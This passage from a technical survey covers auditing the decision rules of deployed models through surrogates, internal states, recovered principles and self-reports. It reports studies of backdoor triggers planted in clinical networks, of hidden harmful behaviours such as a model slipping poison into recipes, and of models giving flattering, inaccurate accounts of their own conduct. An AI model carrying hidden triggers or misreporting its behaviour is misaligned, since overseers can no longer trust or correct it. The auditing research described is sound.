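Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, relied more on reading. Their networks decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist, according to four written rules. Training had left each flawed network with one defect. It either ignored a rule, applied a shifted limit, or contained a hidden trigger that switched off a rule in a narrow range of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, received the rules and the weights but could not run code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks.

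Opus 5.5 found most of the same flaws faster by querying the networks. With at most 150 test requests per network, it detected an example of every ignored rule and of the shifted limit in two to three minutes each, but its descriptions were rougher. Tests fully confirmed five of the 11 deviations it reported from queries and partly confirmed another five.

Neither kind of access reliably found hidden triggers. Each found one in three. The trigger affected only requests that named a missing body structure and had a treatment volume of 212 to 216 cubic centimetres. If a fifth of test requests name a missing structure and volumes are spread evenly over the permitted range, about one request in 400 meets both conditions. Reading the weights also didn't reliably show that a network was healthy. Opus 5.5 cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer.

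The weights were most useful for repairs. Opus 5.5 fixed each of the 16 flaws it had found by changing a median of three of the network's 433 parameters, few enough for a physicist to review. Some repairs failed badly when the network ran in lower-precision arithmetic, as such networks often do, and it sent every request to automated planning. A repaired model therefore needs testing on the software that will run it.

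Internal states made the biggest difference in J-Miner, which can't produce its rules without them. Its rules matched 88.8% of the classifier's decisions on average, compared with 71.7% for rules of the same size based on the literal words in the text. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of internal states, because literal words are a crude alternative. An analyst with query access could have a language model tag each message for tone or topic and then fit a rule to the tags, but Gao and colleagues did not try this.

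An analyst with internal access can also interfere with the computation. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, search for a few internal activations that, when switched off, cause rule-related behaviour to break down. The search worked better when they divided the data according to a rule that was already nearly faithful, so a good surrogate can help locate the mechanism behind the behaviour. Switching off an activation can show that the behaviour depends on it, but not that the activation is enough to produce the behaviour.

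### Choosing between a short rule, a long surrogate and an internal readout

The choice depends mainly on who will use the result and for what.

| | Suitable for | Poor choice when | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | Asking managers whether they want a rule, or explaining a decision to a customer | Many attributes each have a small effect | What do the cases it gets wrong have in common? |
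| Long surrogate | Searching for unknown exceptions, or predicting the model's answers in bulk | A person has to read and approve it | Does each reported problem show up in new queries? |
| Internal readout | Models that read free text, or questions about what information a model uses | Only the vendor can see inside the model | Does the rule still match when it runs on the model's real states, and do changes to those states have the predicted effect? |

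A short decision tree is enough to describe the refund model's rules if it uses only three attributes. If the model also takes the customer's message as input, examining its internal states may show which features of the message affect its decisions, provided that the shop has the model's files. If a vendor runs the model, the shop has to rely on queries and would do better to work on varied test messages than to negotiate for the weights.

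The forms also work well in sequence. An analyst can use a long surrogate to search for exceptions, confirm the promising ones with fresh queries, and then write them up as a short rule. For example, the surrogate might show approvals after day 30 becoming more common with customer standing. The analyst would then query on either side of each suspected limit to locate it, and use matched pairs, which change one attribute at a time, to confirm that standing affects approval.

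The analyst must then measure fidelity again, because the short rule will not match the model as often as the surrogate did. If the shop's long surrogate matches 99% of decisions and the short rule in the final report matches 94%, the report should give 94%. Explanations written by a language model need the same check. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small model to reproduce another model's estimates and explain them in plain language. The explanations were just as fluent when the original estimates were poor.

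## Turning logged choices into written principles

The rules recovered so far rely on attributes that someone had already named, such as days since purchase, or that J-Miner extracted from internal states. But many logs hold only text and a choice, without the reason for it. The most common example is from language model training, where an annotator reads a request and two possible replies and picks the better one. Language models can now turn such a log into a short list of principles in plain language, such as "select the more polite reply". Researchers call this list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write the list by hand.

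### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses that method by recovering the list from the choices. Its algorithm, ICAI, has five steps.

1. **Generate candidates.** A language model sees one pair of replies with the choice and proposes several principles that could explain it. It then does the same for the other pairs.
2. **Cluster them.** Different pairs often lead to nearly the same principle. Software converts each principle into numbers that represent its meaning and groups principles whose numbers are close.
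3. **Remove duplicates.** The software keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. **Test each principle.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records a vote for the first reply, for the second, or "not relevant". The software compares these votes with the logged choices.
5. **Filter.** The software drops principles that don't help to reconstruct the choices and, by default, those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

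A language model checks the finished list by using it to predict the choices, preferably on pairs that the first five steps did not use.

Testing and filtering, the last two steps, matter most. In a planted-rule test, where the rules are known in advance, Findeis and colleagues made up 30 choices from three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. With the recovered lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 87% of the choices on average. When the researchers skipped testing and filtering and picked principles at random, it reproduced 52%, about the same as chance. A principle from step 1 is therefore only a guess until it is tested, even if it sounds sensible.

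A principle that described exactly the 12 requests that depend on the 45-day exception would be relevant to only 1.2% of the shop's log. That is below the 10% limit, so ICAI would discard it. An analyst looking for exceptions should lower the limit and read the rare principles that were nearly always right.

### When a deployed model made the choices

Findeis and colleagues built ICAI for preference datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring the traits of models' replies, notes that ICAI doesn't natively support analysing a model, so an analyst has to adapt the five steps to use them on a deployed model.

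Business systems usually log single decisions instead of pairs. The analyst can show the language model one request with its outcome and count each principle as a vote for "approve", for "refuse" or for neither. The choices now come from the system under study, so the share of them that the list of principles reconstructs is the list's fidelity to that system.

That share can mislead if the model that applies the list tends to make the same choices as the model that produced the log, even without the list. Findeis and colleagues had this problem with AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human choices between replies. GPT-4o agreed with most of the choices without a list, so a list could hardly raise the agreement. They therefore reversed every choice in a sample. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. An analyst should also run the test with and without the list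 and credit the list only with the difference.

A deployed model also has an advantage over human annotators because the analyst can query it again. In the AlpacaEval pairs where a preference for numbered lists was relevant, the annotators chose the reply with the numbered list 73% of the time. They may like numbered lists, or they may prefer careful replies, which may contain more of them. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method can't show which principles the annotators used. If a model made the choices, the analyst can remove the numbering from one reply, resubmit the pair and see whether the choice changes.

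*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed for models from the start and applies it to two guard models, which label text as harmful or harmless. A language model proposes reasons for each possible label, and a separate technique finds the words that most influenced the decision. The method drops any reason that those words don't support, then merges similar reasons into general rules. Each rule can also include reasons against the label. For example, a guard model might label "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" harmful because it asks about making weapons, despite the video game context.

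Across seven datasets, the rules matched the guard models on 57% to 98% of cases. In a small user study, people who had read the rules predicted only 60% of the labels correctly, about the same as the 58% for people who had read rules from an older method. The study's prompts came from a dataset on which the new rules matched only 74% of one guard model's labels and 60% of the other's, so the readers' low accuracy was partly due to the rules.

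### Discoverer, annotator and executor

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into three roles. The discoverer proposes the principles. The annotator applies each principle to each case and records the resulting vote. The executor is the person, program or model that turns the list of principles into a decision. In ICAI, language models fill all three roles, so it is easy to overlook how much the executor contributes.

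Clifford and colleagues describe each principle by its coverage, the share of cases to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those cases in which it favors the option that was chosen. The numbered-list principle had 12% coverage and 73% accuracy on AlpacaEval.

A principle's high accuracy means little if it applies to very few comparisons. In one run on AlpacaEval, half of the selected principles applied to at most 0.4% of the training comparisons, or about two in 520. At least half had 100% accuracy on the training comparisons they covered, but their average accuracy on new comparisons was 59%.

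The experiments used three datasets of human choices between replies: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. On each dataset, Clifford and colleagues ran the process with six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1, which gave 18 combinations. Each list had up to 30 principles. They then gave the same lists to five executors:

- A language-model judge reads the whole list and picks a reply.
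- A majority vote picks the reply that more of the applicable principles favour.
- A priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies.
- A decision tree learns from the training choices how to combine the votes.
- Boosted trees do the same with many small trees.

A further procedure, ICAI+, is meant to improve the principles. It tests each candidate early on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. The discoverer then rewrites the borderline ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed. Many rewritten principles contain an exception. One favours concrete details except when the user asks for brevity.

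The table gives averages over the 18 combinations, on comparisons not used to build the lists.

| Executor | Choices reconstructed, original principles | Choices reconstructed, refined principles | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
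| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The judge and the majority vote used the same list of original principles but disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. The judge reconstructed more choices, but Clifford and colleagues attribute part of its lead to criteria that aren't in the list. A judge can ignore a vague principle, resolve a conflict between principles in a way the list doesn't specify, or add a consideration that nobody wrote down. After refinement, the judge's lead shrank to about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. A team that needs an auditable rule can therefore use the majority vote with little loss of accuracy.

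Refinement barely changed the judge's own result, even though the refined principles applied to more cases. The coverage and accuracy of single principles thus predict poorly how well a whole list performs. Two accurate principles may nearly duplicate each other, and a broad one may leave the hard part of the decision to the executor.

The results also depend on which model annotates. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they voted for the same reply 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. A single model repeating the task matched its own votes 81% of the time, even at temperature zero. So some of the disagreement between models is variation between runs, and the rest comes from interpreting the principles differently.

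Readers can interpret a vaguely worded rule in different ways. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether replies complied with each of 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was over 85%. Telling all five models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement. An analyst can often replace a vague term in a recovered rule with a precise one, such as "at least ten years" instead of "long-standing".

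### Different lists that fit equally well

Clifford and colleagues also compared two lists that different models derived from PRISM. A judge using DeepSeek's list reconstructed 65.7% of the test choices, and one using GPT-4o-mini's list reconstructed 66.0%. The lists had little in common. DeepSeek's favoured replies that show understanding of the user's concern and consider relationships. GPT-4o-mini's favoured replies that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow.

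The researchers picked this pair because its scores were so close, so the pair doesn't show how often this happens. Still, as with surrogates, a good score doesn't prove that a list is the right explanation. Someone who had seen only DeepSeek's list might have concluded that the annotators valued empathy.

With a deployed model, the analyst can query the model as well as compare scores. One approach is to derive two lists of principles with different discoverers, find cases where they predict different decisions, and submit those cases to the model. If one list predicts the model's answers much better, the analyst can discard the other. If neither does, the model may be using something that both lists lack.

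### A conflict between two principles

Suppose the shop's model learned the 45-day exception exactly, and the log now includes the customers' messages and how long each has been a customer. All 1,000 requests are for $500 or less. The recovered list has four principles:

| Principle | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve returns made within 30 days | 90% | 100% |
| Approve requests from long-standing customers | 20% | 96% |
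| Refuse returns made after 30 days | 10% | 88% |
| Refuse if the customer apologises for being late | 5% | 88% |

The customer of twelve years returns the $80 kettle on day 40 and apologises for the delay. One principle on the list favours a refund because she is a long-standing customer, but two count against it because she is late, so a majority vote refuses the refund. A priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies, the one about long-standing customers, and approves it. The model also approves the refund, so the priority vote looks like the better way to apply the principles.

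Now suppose she comes on day 50 instead. All four principles vote as before, so the priority vote again approves the refund, but this time the model refuses it, as the majority vote predicts.

The votes are identical on both days but the decisions differ, so no method of combining the votes can be right both times. The list lacks the 45-day limit. A language-model judge that sees the dates might get both cases right by guessing a limit, but that limit would come from the judge, not the list.

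### Adding precedence and exceptions

A list of principles is a rule only if it settles which principle prevails in a conflict and where each one stops applying. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six judge models had to fill these gaps themselves. The models received 500 conversations and up to 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published specification, with no order of precedence. Each model judged replies against the whole list at once and against every rule separately. A reply that breaks one rule should count as breaking the list, but the two sets of verdicts contradicted each other in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole list.

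Liao and colleagues then had software rewrite the list to make it less ambiguous. In the two best versions, the software added explicit statements of which rules take precedence. With one judge model, these versions made 18% and 21% of the conversations newly consistent and 4% newly inconsistent. One version puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules, and the other does the reverse. The researchers accepted both as valid readings of the original list. Someone who recovers such a list from a deployed model therefore still has to find out which order the model follows.

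When two principles conflict, the analyst can use the log to count how often the model follows each one. If it nearly always follows the same one, that principle takes precedence. In the shop's log, "approve requests from long-standing customers" and "refuse returns made after 30 days" conflict in 20 cases, of which the model approved 12 and refused 8. It follows neither principle consistently, so another condition must be involved. Sorting the 20 cases by the day of the return shows that the model approved all 12 returns made by day 45 and refused all 8 made later. Querying the model about returns made on days 45 and 46 would then confirm the limit.

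An ordered list can express the result. The first line that applies decides the case.

1. Refuse any refund of more than $500.
2. Approve returns up to day 30.
3. Approve returns up to day 45 from customers of at least ten years' standing.
4. Refuse everything else.

The order of the lines matters here. Swapping the first two would give a refund to a customer who returned a $600 oven on day 10. A decision table avoids this problem because it lists every combination of conditions, so the order of its rows doesn't matter.

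| Amount | Day of return | Customer's standing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $500 | Any | Any | Refuse |
| Up to $500 | 1 to 30 | Any | Approve |
| Up to $500 | 31 to 45 | At least ten years | Approve |
| Up to $500 | 31 to 45 | Under ten years | Refuse |
| Up to $500 | After 45 | Any | Refuse |

Each request matches exactly one row, so the rows can be in any order and a reviewer can check them for gaps and overlaps. Two people who apply this table to the same request will reach the same decision if they agree on the facts.

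If the log contains too few conflicts, the analyst has to construct some, and these should resemble the cases the system handles. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities on a general values questionnaire with their priorities in concrete conflicts and found widespread shifts. Question format may also matter. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' priorities changed when the test moved from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

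Tables and ordered lists suit decisions that depend on a few conditions. A table covering every combination of votes would need nine rows for two principles, since each can favour either side or not apply, but about 200 trillion rows for 30. An ordered list stays short, but it is poorly suited to decisions that add up many weak considerations. Clifford and colleagues proved that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles that is at least 16,384 end points, while a tree for an ordered list of the same principles needs only 59. If the deployed model seems to weigh many considerations at once, the analyst should state the rule as a vote count or a weighted sum, like the surrogates with numerical terms in the stroke study.

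Whatever form the rule takes, its fidelity holds only for the person or model that applied it in the test. If a language model applied the list, the analyst should record that model's version and prompt, as for the deployed model. If the shop wants its clerks to apply the list by hand, some of them should first try it on past requests.

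## Asking a model which rules it follows

The methods so far infer a model's rules from its decisions or its internal states. If the model can write text, an analyst can also ask it, just as a team replacing an old program can interview the staff. Like a clerk, the shop's model will probably answer "30 days", because that limit is common in the refund policies in its training data. It might give the same answer if it had learned nothing from the shop's archive, so the answer is weak evidence of the rule it follows.

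The model's account also can't cover the other parts of the deployed system, such as a threshold or a clerk's override.

### From an answer to a test

An answer becomes useful once the analyst can derive predictions from it and check them.

1. **Ask in a fresh context.** The conversation should contain none of the model's earlier decisions, because the model could work out a rule from those as any reader could. The analyst should ask several times and in different words, both with the system instructions and without them, to see whether the model is only repeating a rule it finds there.
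2. **Turn each answer into predictions.** "Loyal customers get more time" predicts nothing definite, so the analyst should ask for numbers. "45 days after ten years" predicts that a request on day 40 succeeds with ten years' standing and fails with nine.
3. **Get a guess from general knowledge.** A model that has never seen the shop's data can guess how a shop would decide. If the shop trained its model from a general-purpose one, the general-purpose version is the best source for this guess.
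4. **Submit the cases.** Each request goes into its own context. The analyst then counts how many decisions the answer predicts correctly and how many the guess does.
5. **Change the attribute the model named.** If the decisions stay the same, that attribute probably isn't the reason for them.

Suppose the shop's model learned the 45-day exception exactly. The table shows how different answers would score on the 1,200 evenly spread requests used earlier to test surrogates.

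| Source | Stated rule | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from general knowledge | 30 days for everyone | 87.5% |
| The shop's model | 30 days for everyone | 87.5% |
| The shop's model | 45 days from five years' standing, otherwise 30 | 93.8% |
| The shop's model | 45 days from ten years' standing, otherwise 30 | 100% |

The first answer from the shop's model scores 87.5%, no better than the guess, so it adds nothing. The second answer gets the limit wrong for 75 requests, but it is still valuable because it points to the customer's standing, and a few queries would then show that the real limit is ten years.

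A model's stated reason for a single decision needs a similar check. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had eight versions of small and mid-sized language models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. Each model named its choice and the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used thousands of these choices to estimate each model's weight for each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a decision is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options. If efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9, and one drug is one level more effective and two levels safer, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.8, so safety is the main reason for choosing that drug.

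The estimated weights predicted 80% of choices on new problems. The model named the attribute with the largest contribution in only 61% of cases. Some of the mismatches were near ties between the two largest contributions. The model named a different attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where these two were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni then removed one attribute at a time from the problem in 314 mismatches. Removing the attribute identified by their weights changed 59% of the choices, while removing the one the model had named changed 36%. The model's stated reasons therefore had some bearing on its choices, but the analysis of past choices found the more influential attribute more often. At the shop, if the model refuses a $450 return on day 50 and gives the amount as its reason, the analyst can resubmit the request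 at $20. A second refusal would show that the amount didn't decide the case.

### Rules that researchers trained in

The clearest tests start with a rule the researchers chose. An early example is *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024). The researchers showed models short strings of words labeled "True" or "False". The labels followed a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". They checked that a model could label new strings, then asked it to state the rule. On the three rules each model had applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 72% of attempts and the older GPT-3 in 7%. They also trained GPT-3 further until it applied ten of the rules reliably. It then stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts, and after training on correct explanations it still scored zero on seven of the ten.

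The labelled strings were in the prompt when the models answered, so GPT-4 could have found the rule by reading them. But an analyst who asks about the refund exception wants to know whether a model can report a rule it learned in training.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report the rules they follow. They invented 100 shoppers, each making one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a condo. Each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per shopper without showing them the weights. They then used the models' choices in 50 new decisions per shopper to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate contexts, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

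The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The reports must therefore reflect some knowledge of the trained rule. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, too little to reproduce the decisions. Training the models to report the weights of half the shoppers raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

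*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, and the results were more mixed. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the trained weights faithfully. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reported and trained weights ended up negative. Among the Gemma-4 models tested, strong reporting also appeared only at 31 billion parameters.

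Accurate reports also came late in training. At checkpoint 1000 of a separate run with the 32-billion-parameter model, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights in use at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000 the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that reports improve once training stores the preferences in earlier layers, where the model can put them into words with abilities it already has. In a 14-billion-parameter model that otherwise reported poorly, limiting the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much better. A model can therefore apply a rule well long before it can describe it, so good decisions don't show that the description is reliable.

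Training a model to follow a rule can even make it worse at reporting that rule. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar when choosing ingredients for a dish. One version was trained on recipes in which software had replaced the five ingredients, and the other was rewarded for leaving them out. The share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also asked the model, for each dish, which ingredients a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. Before training, it named an average of 0.48 of the five. After training, the version trained on recipes named 0.16 and the version trained by reward named 0.07.

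Not every dish calls for all five ingredients, so even a perfect report would average fewer than five per dish. Before training, the model listed at least one of them as a chef's normal choice for 93% of the dishes, so a full report should average at least about 0.9. After training, that share fell to 36% and 14%. The model had largely stopped naming these ingredients, even when writing about other people's cooking, and it can't report a ban on garlic without writing "garlic". An analyst would learn almost nothing by asking this model for its rules, but could find the bans within minutes by reading its recipes.

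### How much general knowledge explains

Outside such experiments, rules are rarely random, and a model can guess many of them from what it has read about AI systems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how accurate such guesses are. They used nine public tests of behaviour, on topics such as demographic bias and lying under pressure, and nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. In one test, a user disputes the model's correct answers to exam questions. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model gave in on each subject, asked it to predict those rates, and then asked the same question in other ways. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour.

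| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
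| Other models' measured behaviour, with no question asked | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The 0.28 in the next row makes it doubtful that the models have any self-knowledge, though an auditor who had only the 0.24 might have credited them with some. The models didn't do better with their own track record either. A separate model that read the same record predicted their behaviour more accurately than they did, scoring 0.28 against their 0.19.

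Naming the model in the question consistently made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. *AgentHabit* found a similar pattern in everyday tasks.

In *AgentHabit* (2026), which compares 14 models, the models answered a questionnaire 96% of the time that they typically admit their mistakes openly, but they did so in only 23% of the observed behaviour. The instructions had asked for typical behaviour, not the ideal. Two studies of 25 models each also found a gap between self-reports and behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of their own wordiness had almost no relation to how many words they wrote (a correlation of 0.12). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*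 (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly even when the test situations closely followed the wording of the questionnaire.

The same comparison has weakened the stronger claim that models can observe their own internal states. In one earlier experiment, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that a simple classifier could predict the labels at least as well from the input text alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models, which sometimes noticed and named it, though Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often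 reported an inserted pattern in that condition too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual without identifying its source.

### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the studies asked about different kinds of rule. Plunkett and colleagues asked about weights that the model uses each time it makes a particular choice. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations, and they suggest that a model never computes such a rate while answering a single request, so it has none to report. If they are right, the shop's model might be able to report that ten years' standing matters, but not how often it refuses late returns.

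Model size and training also matter. Agarwal's model had 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models' reports were also poor at that size, so a larger model might list more of its bans. This isn't certain, because the 32-billion-parameter model's reports were also poor at checkpoint 1000.

The wording of the question can change the result completely. Agarwal measured the 90% compliance by asking the model which ingredients it would personally choose for a dish. When the trained models wrote full recipes instead, 94% and 96% of the recipes contained none of the five ingredients. The models' answers about what they would use therefore matched their recipes well, but their answers about what they would avoid were nearly useless. In another test, answers about single dishes predicted which ingredients the model would leave out with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for guessing from how often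 it left out each ingredient. The 87.8% figure may not apply to the trained models, because the model in this test left garlic out of only 19% of dishes.

An analyst at the shop should likewise ask both "Which exceptions do you make?" and "Would you approve this return on day 40?". But the more specific the question, the more it resembles an ordinary query, and the less its answer shows about whether the model can state its rule.

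Whether the question comes before or after the decision also matters. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a small OpenAI model forecast 59 basketball games nine times each. They asked it in advance which factual questions its forecasts would differ on, then compared its answers with the questions on which the finished forecasts did differ. After they grouped equivalent questions, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with the 39.2% expected if both lists had been drawn at random from the same pool. Questions taken from one finished forecast came closer to the expected overlap (18.8% against 25.1%), but covered only 29% of the questions found by comparing all nine. When a model's decisions vary between runs, an analyst will learn more by collecting its reasons over many runs than by asking once beforehand.

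Finally, the strength of a result depends on the baseline. Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences that they had not trained into the models, and the models' reports correlated with these at 0.46 and 0.40. These correlations are much weaker evidence than the 0.54 for the random weights, though they are close in size. Atkinson and colleagues found that even untrained models do better than chance on such preferences, probably because common sense guides both the choice and the report.

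### Tests on frontier models

Newer models are better at stating a rule when they can see examples of it. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a test close to the refund case, in which several parties share a public rule but have private exceptions to it. A frontier model received the public rule and 30 records per party, and the rules it wrote were right on 96.9% of all valid inputs. This task is much harder than spotting the word "lizard". Two runs on the same material gave identical answers on the test cases, but the rules they stated differed on 450 valid inputs. A team that uses a model this way should therefore compare the rules from several runs and look at the inputs where they disagree.

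There is much less evidence of progress in reporting what the visible text doesn't show. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, these frontier models reported on themselves no more accurately than smaller models did, though the margin of error leaves room for a modest improvement. Where the frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better.

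In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without system instructions, which model they were. The models gave the right family but not the right version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lighter Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated similar overall capabilities for themselves. Variengien suggests that models may base their picture of themselves mainly on texts about earlier models. An analyst should therefore take the version number from the vendor's records, never from the model's answer.

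None of these studies trained a known rule into a current frontier model and then asked the model to state it, the test that would matter most for the shop. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of experiments with inserted concepts, calls the results "fairly messy", and notes that outsiders can't directly examine the most promising models. Those models may be better at introspection than the open ones, but the companies that run them would have to show it.

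### A source of rules to test

Plunkett and colleagues propose that researchers treat self-reports as hypotheses to investigate, and the evidence supports that use. The analyst can rule out a false suggestion with a few queries, and a true one can save a long search, especially if it involves a factor the analyst hadn't thought of varying, such as the tone of the customer's message. To get more suggestions, the analyst can ask the model about groups of customers and kinds of goods separately, and ask what would have changed a particular decision.

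A team with access to the model's parameters and training data can train an add-on that helps the model report its own behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) planted seven hidden behaviours, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes, in copies of a 14-billion-parameter model. For each copy, they trained a small add-on that keeps the internal pattern associated with the copy's training data active while it answers general questions about itself. The add-ons revealed all seven behaviours. An earlier method, which trains one add-on on many other models, missed some entirely, and in those cases more than 95% of its answers described a behaviour the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of such false reports but didn't eliminate them, so its output needs testing too.

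The more serious risk is that nobody tests an answer because it is reassuring. The analyst learns almost nothing from an answer that the shop's model makes no exceptions, since a model with the 45-day exception could easily give the same answer. The analyst still has to search for exceptions in the logs and by querying the model, as if nobody had asked. If the answer mentions extra time for loyal customers, the analyst should query the model on both sides of each limit in the answer and record the limits found in the model's decisions.

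## Testing whether a recovered rule matches the model

The analyst has to test a recovered rule against the model's decisions before anyone compares it with policy, whether the rule came from a log, a surrogate, a list of principles or the model's own account. A small error in the rule can lead to a completely wrong conclusion about whether the model obeys the policy, and a short calculation shows when this can happen.

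### How the rule's error limits what it can show

Let d(a, b) be the share of cases on which a and b give different decisions. Fidelity is 1 − d(rule, model), and conformance is 1 − d(model, specification). The analyst can calculate d(rule, specification) by applying the rule and the specification to the same cases, but wants to know d(model, specification).

If the rule and the specification decide a case differently, the model can't agree with both, so it disagrees with at least one of them. Counting such cases over the whole set gives

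d(rule, specification) ≤ d(rule, model) + d(model, specification).

The lower bound on conformance given earlier, rewritten with d, is

d(model, specification) ≤ d(rule, model) + d(rule, specification).

Together, the two lines give

|d(rule, specification) − d(model, specification)| ≤ d(rule, model).

A model's true rate of policy violations can differ from the recovered rule's rate by as much as the rule's error in matching the model. Suppose the rule departs from the policy on 1% of cases, and the analyst knows only that it disagrees with the model on at most 2%. The model may then break the policy in anywhere from 0% to 3% of cases, so someone has to look at the model's decisions to determine whether it breaks the policy at all.

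In the refund case, suppose we have 10,000 of the model's decisions and a record of each customer's standing. The 45-day exception covers 120 of the requests. The model approves 102 of these and refuses 18, and it follows the written policy on all the others.

| Candidate rule | Decisions that differ from the model's | Fidelity | Wrong among the 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy: 30 days for everyone | 102 | 98.98% | 85% |
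| 45-day rule: 45 days from ten years' standing, otherwise 30 | 18 | 99.82% | 15% |

The two rules differ in fidelity by less than one percentage point, but the written policy is wrong for 85% of the customers for whom the rules give different results.

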